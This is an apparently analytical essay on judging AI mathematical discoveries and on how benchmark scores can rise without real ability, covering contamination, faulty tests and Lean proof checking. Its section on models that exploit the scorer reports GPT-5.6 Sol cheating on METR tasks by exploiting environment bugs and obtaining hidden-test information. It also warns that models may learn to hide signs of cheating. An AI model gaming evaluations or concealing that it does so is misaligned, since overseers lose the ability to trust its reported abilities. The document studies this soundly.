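Most mathematics benchmarks use problems with known answers. One of the hardest is FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the benchmark's hardest section, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

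The problems changed between the earlier and later scores. Epoch published a corrected set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. A model gets no credit for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong, so the correction may have raised scores a little, but it can't explain most of such a large rise.

Outsiders also have to trust the companies. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and in 2025 it had access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch used for scoring, along with their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20, so it can at least check whether OpenAI's models do better on the 28.

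First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, comes closer to original research. Its contributors supplied ten problems from their own work, which they had solved without publishing the proofs. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems, and expert referees gave at least one passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. The systems had no published proofs to copy, but the test only covered problems that people could already solve.

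An open problem has no known answer, so a proposed solution is hard to grade. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions, chose the ones he thought hardest and most interesting, and the benchmark contains them as 68 conjectures written in Lean. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in a single attempt, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours, and without internet access.

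Astra, tested before its release, solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch's further attempts, some with larger budgets, reportedly brought Astra's total to 5. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a good argument and then exhaust its budget translating it into Lean.

Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI. Later models may learn public solutions in training, so each problem is a good test only for a while.

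### What a solution leaves unsettled

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it credited to an early version of Astra. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried. A system with a 1% chance of solving any given open problem has a 95% chance of solving at least one if its developer tries 300. Without the number of attempts, readers can't tell the announcement of that result from one about a system that succeeds nearly every time.

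The mathematician Terence Tao made the same complaint about AI mathematics in general in a 2026 lecture, which Adamczewski and Bloom cite. He added that developers often don't disclose the cost, how much mathematicians guided the model, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. A benchmark with a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget resolves most of these issues, but it doesn't show whether a solution contains a new idea.

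The choice of problem also matters, since some problems may be open only because few people have tried them. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved first were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Bloom makes an exception for three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. He calls their solution a watershed in AI's ability to do meaningful mathematical research. But even the problems in his own selection aren't fully independent of each other. Seven of them concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), and one new insight might solve all seven.

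OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main result of any of its ten August problems for at least a decade. Experts who studied the proofs told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Nobody had published those solutions, so the model did more than copy, but it had more to build on than OpenAI's announcement suggested.

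People also make worthwhile discoveries by recombining existing ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often arrange existing ideas in a new way, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. Experts can take a long time to tell this kind of solution apart from one that contains a significant new idea.

### The Navier-Stokes run

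The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had been unable to determine whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a case where this happens, known as a "blow-up".

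OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually full account of who did what. Staff heard a rumour on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set their new model to work on all the open ones. They gave different groups of agents (copies of the model that could run code and message one another) different versions of the question. When one group solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier-Stokes and showed them that solution. Later they used software to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed these on to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and took about 88 hours.

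People chose the problem, decided when to concentrate on it and managed the exchange of ideas. OpenAI says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results, which suggests that no mathematician was giving them the next step. The system's known failures include the other Millennium problems, but OpenAI moved agents off those early, so this is weak evidence that the model couldn't have solved them.

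Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a method that stacks infinitely many well-behaved flows into a "cascade" that blows up. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the combined flow needed an outside force that wasn't smooth, while the prize problem requires a smooth one. Quanta credits two AI-assisted teams with apparently taking this last step. One was OpenAI's, and the other was Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had announced a blow-up for the Euler equations twelve hours earlier.

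Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that Buckmaster thinks OpenAI's run followed their programme, while Alpöge thinks the proof looks more like a different Euler proof that the pair had.

Even open problems don't fully protect a test from leaks, because unpublished ideas can reach a model if researchers type them into a chatbot. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's models in their research. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It considers this unlikely and says the proofs differ significantly.

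### What the proof checker establishes

Lean confirms that a proof written in code establishes the statement at the top of the file. A person must still confirm that this is the statement mathematicians care about. Lean also does not check whether the proof in the accompanying paper matches the one in the code.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate the second problem with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They asked Astra to translate into Lean a bad proof of this fact that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That factorization is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1 and the polynomial equals 1. Astra returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A model that only has to produce code that passes can repair or replace an argument while translating it.

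Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in the Navier-Stokes work. To control a certain function, one lemma in the paper requires four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound on the pressure by a different argument. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

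The theorem appears to hold, which helps anyone who only wants to know whether a model can prove hard theorems. But the readable version may describe a proof that nobody has verified, so it is less useful for finding the idea behind the proof.

In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the model behind the Navier-Stokes result, and later that month it claimed to have proved that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The same day he and Buckmaster claimed to have shown that Navier-Stokes solutions can blow up with no outside force. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman had called the forced case that OpenAI solved "far more questionable" than this one, though OpenAI's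 version matches one of the official statements of the prize problem.

The table is current as of late November. The last three rows draw on Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* and Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (2026).

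| Result | Formal proof | Outside checks | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier-Stokes with a smooth force | Complete in Lean | Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the code with the paper | No assurance that the written proof is right |
| 722 manuscripts | Lean proofs for many, not all | Epoch lists many of the Erdős solutions as solved | OpenAI warns that the rest could contain errors |
| Yang-Mills, existence only | About 1 million lines of Lean | Five physicists chosen by OpenAI confirmed that the code addresses the right problem | OpenAI hasn't released the 1,147-page written proof |
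| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean | Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it | Nobody outside the team has reported confirming that the statement is the right one |
| Navier-Stokes with no force | Depends on a numerical certificate that the pair haven't released | None reported | The certificate |

Most of these results are probably correct. James Maynard of the University of Oxford put his confidence in the Riemann proof at 98 or 99%. But very few people understand any of them. The physicists who approved the Yang-Mills proof said they didn't claim to fully understand the written version, and Alpöge says he isn't yet expert in the parts of his own proof that Claude worked out.

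### Science without a proof checker

A model can use the proof checker Lean to discard its bad arguments, but most sciences have no comparable tool. It is also harder to establish a model's contribution when the evidence comes from a laboratory.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen then told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts can be true. Claude may have noticed something in the findings that the group had missed, or it may have stated a conclusion that the group had nearly reached. Comparing the group's dated notes with the full record of what Claude received and wrote might settle the dispute. Repeating the experiment wouldn't, because the biology could be sound in either case.

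In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) controlled what the model received. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, then asked researchers who had written the papers to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and access to the web, but they couldn't look up the answers.

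The agents did all the engineering without human help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

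The problem was mostly poor judgement. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors, but the agents dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both spent less than half of their budgets for model use. The agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which often made the same criticisms that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than changing the research.

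A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar results. But the study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that the papers came from AI and had themselves already answered the questions in their own way. Both models are older than Astra and the model that worked on Navier-Stokes. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with newer models.

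The contrast with mathematics has at least two possible explanations. Models may be able to produce good ideas in any field but need something like Lean to check which ones work. Or they may be good at long searches through combinations of known techniques, which are more useful in mathematics than in deciding what is worth finding out. Giving the agents expert feedback after each experiment could help distinguish these explanations. If they then abandoned weak designs and found better ones, they had lacked a way to evaluate their ideas. If they kept adding caveats, as they did with the AI reviews, better feedback wouldn't be enough.

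### When to credit a model with a discovery

To credit a model with a discovery, we need to know which step was missing beforehand and who supplied it. That requires a record of the relevant literature and of everything the researchers told the model, including unpublished work. We also need a record of the failed attempts, because if a model proposes a hundred ideas and a scientist recognises the good one, the scientist has done part of the work. If a program such as Lean picks it out instead, we can reasonably credit the system with that part too.

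By this standard the Riemann proof is joint work. Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him, he says, and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. In the Navier-Stokes run, OpenAI's staff seem to have managed the work without contributing mathematics, so the model deserves most of the credit for the last step. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa deserve a good deal of credit for the earlier steps, especially if Buckmaster is right about the route. We can't assign credit for the enzyme without the records.

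Crediting someone with a result is different from crediting them with a new concept. A person who finishes someone else's research programme has made a real discovery, but may not have introduced any concept that other people will need.

### Were the predictions wrong?

Benson-Tilsen's first two predictions were that language models probably wouldn't soon come up with many interesting mathematical concepts, or do insightful science, unaided.

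There is a good case that models have now done both. Experts who knew the cascade method couldn't make its force smooth, and OpenAI's system found a blow-up with a smooth force in less than four days. The proof very likely introduced new constructions. OpenAI has released hundreds of other results, which should be enough for "many". If mathematics counts as a science, and if choosing the problem and managing the agents don't count as aid, the second prediction has failed too. Human mathematicians also rely on earlier work and on colleagues who suggest problems.

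The counterargument is that Benson-Tilsen was talking about concepts, while the evidence is about theorems. OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, says that "if there had been ten Balabans" it would have been finished by the 1990s, which sounds more like a shortage of labour than of ideas. Outside mathematics, the original authors rejected both of the papers in the Kirgis study, and the enzyme work had help if the Copenhagen group's account is right.

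The second prediction looks wrong for mathematics but right so far for experimental science. The first is harder to judge, because any new concepts would be in proofs that almost nobody has managed to read. Anyone who says the proofs contain no new concepts, or that they must, is guessing. Mathematicians may also, as Demski warned, find an idea obvious once they understand it and no longer count it as creative.

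One protection is to use judgements that experts made in advance. In March 2026 Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are pretty sure that a proof needs either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. His judgement is of limited help because such a connection might be the kind of recombination that Benson-Tilsen doesn't count. Witten's view of the "mass gap", the other half of the Yang-Mills problem, is more useful. He thinks it has no equivalent of Balaban's work to build on and is probably far off. If a model solved it soon without such help, recombination would be a much less convincing explanation.

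The two readings would best be separated by checking whether mathematicians take new definitions or constructions from these proofs and use them on other problems. OpenAI says that its disproof of the unit distance conjecture has already inspired further developments, but people can build on a result without using any concept from its proof. Researchers could sample proofs by models and equally important proofs by people, wait a few years, and count how many new concepts from each group had spread to other problems. If the rates were similar, Benson-Tilsen's first prediction would have been wrong. If mathematicians cited the models' theorems but took new concepts from people's proofs instead, he would have been right about the part he cared about most.

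## How task scores can rise without the ability they stand for

Most tests use questions with known answers rather than something as new as proving an open conjecture. Scores on these tests can rise because models have become more able or because the test is flawed. For example, the questions may be in the training data, or the scoring may reward the wrong thing. Some researchers have therefore looked at failures instead. If a system makes a mistake that nobody who understood the question would make, it presumably doesn't understand the question.

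### Lists of failures

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tried this on GPT-3 in 2020. They wrote the beginnings of short everyday stories and had the model continue them. In one, someone with a bad cold absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Their article *GPT-3, Bloviator* reported major problems in every kind of reasoning they tested.

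The full results were more mixed than the article's examples. Marcus and Davis list 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, drawn from about 80 prompts, most of them run at two settings. GPT-3 succeeded on 71, failed on 70 and gave flawed answers on 16. These numbers don't measure how often GPT-3 failed at common sense in general, because Marcus and Davis designed the prompts to be hard and dropped any that a game running on a version of GPT-3 could handle.

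A list of failures can show that a system is unreliable, but it is much weaker evidence that the system lacks an ability altogether, because readers can't see how often it succeeds on similar problems. Davis describes a later list, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, as somewhat cherry-picked for failure. For one story, he left out about ten runs in which GPT-3 gave the right answer.

Newer models also tended to pass prompts that older ones had failed. In June 2022, Alexander's *My Bet* reported the results of giving old prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marks. Of six that the original GPT-3 had failed, it got four clearly right, and Alexander gave it half a point for a fifth.

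Alexander argues that if models do lack some essential kind of intelligence, these mistakes aren't evidence of that lack, since the next model of the same kind didn't make them. He doesn't conclude that GPT-3 is intelligent, and gives the example of ELIZA, an early chatbot that replies "Hello" if someone says "Hello" in the middle of an hour-long conversation. A programmer could fix that without making ELIZA intelligent.

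*Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) answered by testing the newer version on 80 of their examples, rather than only the six that Alexander chose. It succeeded on 40, failed on 32 and gave flawed answers on 8. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, a smaller change than one would expect from chance variation with so few tests. Davis and Marcus agreed that the new version's mistakes were subtler and that it stuck to the subject better. But their marking was strict. When a diner had no spoon for cold tomato soup, GPT-3 suggested asking the waiter for one, or for a fork or a straw if there weren't any. They counted this as a failure because of the fork.

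Some of GPT-3's answers got worse over time. When asked how many frogs are on a log if there were six, two leave and three join, it correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

Davis and Marcus also pointed out that retesting only a model's failures can reveal improvement but not deterioration. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each of 80 prompts right every time it runs. It will fail about 40 on the first run and then get about 20 of those right on the second, although nothing about it has changed. It would also fail about 20 of the prompts it first got right, but those aren't retested. If six of its failures were retested, it would get at least four right about a third of the time.

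### Why a published failure may disappear

A real improvement on a published example may mean that the model has become better at that kind of problem, or that the example has entered its training data. Critics often explain the right answer when they publish a mistake. Marcus and Davis, for instance, explained that you can get a wide dining table through a narrow doorway by turning it on its side or taking the legs off. A later model could have learned this from their article.

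Fresh variants, which need the same reasoning as the originals but have never been published, can separate the two explanations. Alexander tried a similar example of his own alongside each of the GPT-2 prompts and found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. This is useful evidence, but he doesn't list the variants or their scores.

A critic could do this more carefully by writing 100 prompts, publishing a random 50 and keeping the rest secret. Suppose the current model gets 45% of each half right. If a later model gets 90% right on both halves, it has become better at that kind of problem. If it gets 90% on the published half and still gets 45% on the secret half, it has learned the published examples. If it gets 90% on the published half and 70% on the secret half, about 25 points of the gain on the published half would come from general improvement and 20 from publication.

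### Alexander's bet

Alexander expected larger models to avoid many of these errors, and he bet on this with a commenter named Vitor, using image models as the test case. In 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and some lipstick, but it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when prompted to put it on the fox. Vitor thought that getting such details right would require an actual model of the world.

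They agreed on five prompts, including a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick. The best image model available on 1 June 2025 would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one image was right in every detail. Gwern would judge any disagreement.

According to Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), he claimed victory in September 2022 with images from Google's Imagen, which he thought had got three of the five prompts right. Readers objected, and professional image raters at the data-labelling company Surge credited it with only one. They thought, for example, that the bell on a llama's tail was unclear and that a red basketball was too orange. In January 2024, Surge credited DALL-E 3 with two. On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT 4o got all five right on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander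 had won.

In 2022, Alexander wanted to count a doubtful result as a success, but terms fixed in advance prevented him from winning. The terms were also fairly generous to him. A model that got a prompt right in only 10% of its images would have a 65% chance of at least one correct image in ten. This matters less for 4o, which didn't need the extra attempts.

The bet shows that the errors disappeared within three years, but not that size was the reason, because the terms allowed any image model, however its developers had improved it. Contamination is also hard to rule out completely, since the five prompts had been on a widely read blog the whole time. Alexander did try a new prompt, with a fox that wore lipstick, held a basketball, read a newspaper and had a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. The model couldn't get it quite right, but that prompt was much harder than the original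 five, so the failure doesn't show whether the model had learned the old ones. New prompts of the same difficulty would have been a better check.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in the training data. In 2023, for example, the programmer Horace He tried GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a website that holds programming competitions. GPT-4 solved all 10 problems from before 2021 and none of the 10 recent ones. Its training data ended in September 2021.

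To check whether the recent problems were simply harder, *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* compared problems from different parts of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. Easy problems are very unlikely to have become so much harder in the same week or so that the training data ended. GPT-4 could also produce a link to the right contest when given only a problem's title, although it had no internet access. OpenAI's report tested GPT-4 on recent Codeforces problems, on which it did badly, so this contamination didn't inflate the official score.

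In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) did a larger study of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, using Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. They counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. Among problems of similar difficulty, the models did better on those with more mentions, but only for problems released before the training data ended. If popular problems were just easier in some way that the difficulty ratings missed, the models should also have done better on the popular problems released later.

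Both models are very old, but comparing scores on questions released before and after a model's training cutoff is still a good way to detect contamination. It works only for tests that release similar questions over many years. For most tests, researchers have to look for the questions in the training data, which outsiders usually can't see.

Developers can search the training data for test questions, but they can easily miss some. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from each test question, took three random strings of 50 characters from it and searched for them in the training data. This would miss a question that appeared there with its names and numbers changed, or translated into French.

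Another precaution is a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters that test designers put in their files so that developers can recognise them and exclude them from training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, included one, but parts of it still ended up in GPT-4's training data. A canary string helps only if developers look for it and nobody reposts the questions without it.

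### Shortcuts in the questions

A model can also do well on questions it has never seen because of clues in how people wrote them. This happened with tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Each question has a premise, such as "A man is playing a guitar", and a hypothesis, such as "A man is making music". The model must say whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To produce many questions cheaply, researchers paid people to write hypotheses. Roberts and colleagues cite work in which models that saw only the hypothesis did better on three such datasets than always choosing the most common answer would.

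Suppose the three answers are equally common, and the word "not" appears in 60% of the contradictions but only 10% of the other hypotheses. A program that answers "contradicts" whenever the hypothesis contains "not", and "implies" otherwise, gets 50% right without reading the premises, compared with 33% for guessing. This can happen even if the question writers were careful, because "not" is a natural way to contradict a sentence.

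Researchers can look for unintended clues to the answer by removing the part of the question that should be needed to answer it. If a model still does better than chance, some of its score comes from a shortcut. Researchers can also use simple programs to find and remove questions with obvious clues, but a stronger model may find clues that those programs missed.

### Practice on close variants

Practice on similar questions is harder to classify, because people learn that way too. A law student who works through twenty old exams has prepared for the next one and has probably learned some law. But the essay on GPT-4 argues that any two bar exam questions are more like each other than like the work of a lawyer. A model that has read thousands of them may therefore do well on an exam it has never seen and still be much less useful to a law firm than its mark suggests. The results on puzzles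 and theorems in the last two sections raise a similar question about how far an ability carries over.

One way to check whether a model is working out an answer or recalling it is to change the question so that the familiar answer is wrong. The frog problem could become "There are six frogs on a log. Two leave, and three try to join but fall off." A model that recognises the problem and repeats the familiar answer will answer seven, but the right answer is now four. Changing only the names or numbers is a weaker test, because a model can pass it by applying a practised method without checking that the method fits the situation.

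Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher, found that the version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 got a business-school exam question wrong after she changed some details in ways that wouldn't fool a person. Someone else tried the same prompt on GPT-4 a few times, and it answered correctly each time. GPT-4 may have learned a more general method, or it may have seen more questions of that kind. We can't tell which from one question, but we might from a series of increasingly unusual changes. If GPT-4's success rate fell sharply as soon as the changes went beyond published exams, exposure to similar questions would be the better explanation.

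### Faulty scoring

SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination and bad scoring can make each other worse. The benchmark has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, each with the description posted at the time and the code before the fix. A model has to change the code to pass tests that the model can't see. Experts reviewed the problems in 2024 to remove unfair ones, and for a while the benchmark was the standard test of coding models.

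OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. In one problem, the task was to make a program read a kind of annotation in Python code, but the tests also required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that gave the function another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and 5.1% had other faults.

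The 59.4% is a share of the problems OpenAI audited, which were only those that o3 had trouble with. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best score when OpenAI published its audit was 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the information given. For one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced this setting, and its solution included it. A good programmer who didn't know the later version would have had little reason to add it. On problems like this, the faulty tests favor models trained on later versions of the software and fail solutions that only follow the description.

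OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. The evidence shows that all three had seen some of the problems, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much this raised their scores. Its reasons for abandoning the benchmark don't depend on such an estimate. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

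OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. Over eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken.

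Some faulty tests make models look worse than they are, for example by requiring a function name that the task doesn't mention, which can fail a correct solution. Others make models look better by checking only part of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers judged incomplete checking to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, and the agents judged it to be the main problem in 4.1%. The real figure could be higher, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are more likely to reveal tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient.

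Defenders of a model are therefore often right to reply that a flawed test may understate its ability. In Alexander's reruns, GPT-3 gave a strange continuation to a story about keys left in a pub, but the story had sounded as though the keys were about to turn up somewhere new. When he asked where the keys were, GPT-3 answered correctly. But someone who keeps rewording a question until the model succeeds can overstate its ability just as easily. For a fair comparison, testers would choose several wordings in advance and report the results for all of them.

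We can't correct a score on a faulty benchmark just by moving it up or down. If every broken task in SWE-bench Pro were impossible to pass, no model could score much above 70%, but the best one scored 80.3%, so at least some broken tasks must be passable. A model may pass them because their tests are lenient, because it guessed an unstated requirement, or because it remembered the original code. To find out how much ability the score represents, someone would have to repair the tasks and run the models again.

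### Models that exploit the scorer

A test with sound questions can still give misleading results if the model finds a way to bypass them. The research organisation METR ran into this problem when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model that completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks has a time horizon of four hours. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this differs from how long the model can keep running, and that the model might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

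METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task doesn't allow. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In some cases, it got hold of information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR's estimate of its time horizon depends enormously on what one does with these attempts:

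| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person about twelve hours. It solves four properly, fails three and cheats on three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds on 40% of the tasks, which puts its time horizon below twelve hours. Its success rate rises to 70% if cheating counts as success, or to 57% (four out of seven) if we leave out the tasks it cheated on, and either figure puts its time horizon above twelve hours.

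A few decisions of this kind can change the estimate a lot because the suite has few long tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged it in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks had an estimated length of eight hours or more. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide interval, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work.

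Counting cheating as success is the least defensible of the three, at least for measuring whether the model can do the tasks. Finding a bug in a test environment may take considerable programming skill, but not the skill the task calls for. Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so some of the failures may come from unclear rules.

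Even the 11.3-hour estimate could be too high, because it counts detected cheating as failure but still counts any cheating that METR missed as success. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It believes that GPT-5.6 Sol isn't far ahead of other leading models, based mainly on the long-term trend and the scores on other benchmarks that OpenAI shared.

A better measurement would close each loophole and give the model the same task again. If GPT-5.6 Sol then solved most of the tasks on which it had cheated, the low estimate would have understated its ability, whereas failing them would suggest that its high scores came from the loopholes.

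### Defences and their limits

Keeping questions secret is the most direct defence against contamination. OpenAI now favours tests for which experts write new tasks privately, such as its own GDPval, where trained reviewers also mark the answers. This is expensive, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. People could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its problems and tests were public. Running a secret test through a developer's servers also gives that developer the questions, which it could keep or train on unless it agrees not to.

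Hiding the tests used to grade a model's answers helps only if the model can't access them. METR hid its tests, but GPT-5.6 Sol still obtained information about some of them.

Tests that use fresh questions don't need to keep them secret for long. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) keeps adding problems from programming competitions, and medallists from those competitions label each problem by the kind of algorithm it needs. Each batch can be harder or easier than the last, so scores may change even when the models are no better or worse. Comparing the models with people who attempted the same batch would help. Fresh questions also do little to stop a model from raising its score through practice on close variants.

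Altered questions are better at detecting that kind of practice. But a change may make a question harder in itself, as with Alexander's fox. Researchers can check this by giving both versions to people. If people do equally well on both and a model does much worse on the altered one, the model probably relied on something specific to the original. Once researchers publish the altered versions, developers can train on those too.

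Fixed criteria address a different problem by helping to protect against people changing what counts as success after seeing the result. They still leave room for judgement, as the argument over the orange basketball showed, so it also helps to choose a judge in advance. Fixed criteria also give developers a target, which creates the risk that Goodhart's law describes. A critic could reduce that risk by publishing fixed marking rules but keeping the questions secret until the test.

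None of this would catch every model that exploits its scorer. That requires examining what the model did, including its reasoning if the developer provides it, as OpenAI did for METR. But a developer that trains a model not to show signs of cheating may teach it to hide them. OpenAI says this is why it avoids training against the model's private reasoning, and METR regards that as a good sign. METR also warns that if future models show much less bad behaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection. The rate of detected cheating would then fall without the models cheating less.

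## Clarification questions as a sign of understanding

The tests in the last section score a model's answers, but what a model does when it doesn't have enough information to answer may also be a sign of understanding. Suppose someone says their living room is 6 metres long and asks how many 60-centimetre tiles they need. Any number would be a guess, so the sensible response is to ask how wide the room is.

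Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* to argue that an intelligent system should ask for information as well as solve problems. They point out that psychologists treat a child's ability to notice what is missing from a maths problem as an important sign of intelligence.

Asking about the width looks like strong evidence because it seems to require the model to represent the number of tiles as depending on the room's area, recognise that the user gave only one of the two measurements, and judge that the answer depends on the width rather than on a detail such as the tiles' colour. Training text is full of answers to common questions, but it is less likely to contain the specific detail that a particular user forgot to mention.

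### How a model can ask without understanding

A model can imitate each of these abilities, most easily with a stock question. "Could you provide more context?" suits almost any request, so a model can ask it without any idea of what is missing. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes a user who asks for a tax figure from a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. One model asked for more context, got back little more than the original question, and gave a wrong total. Another asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and gave the right figure.

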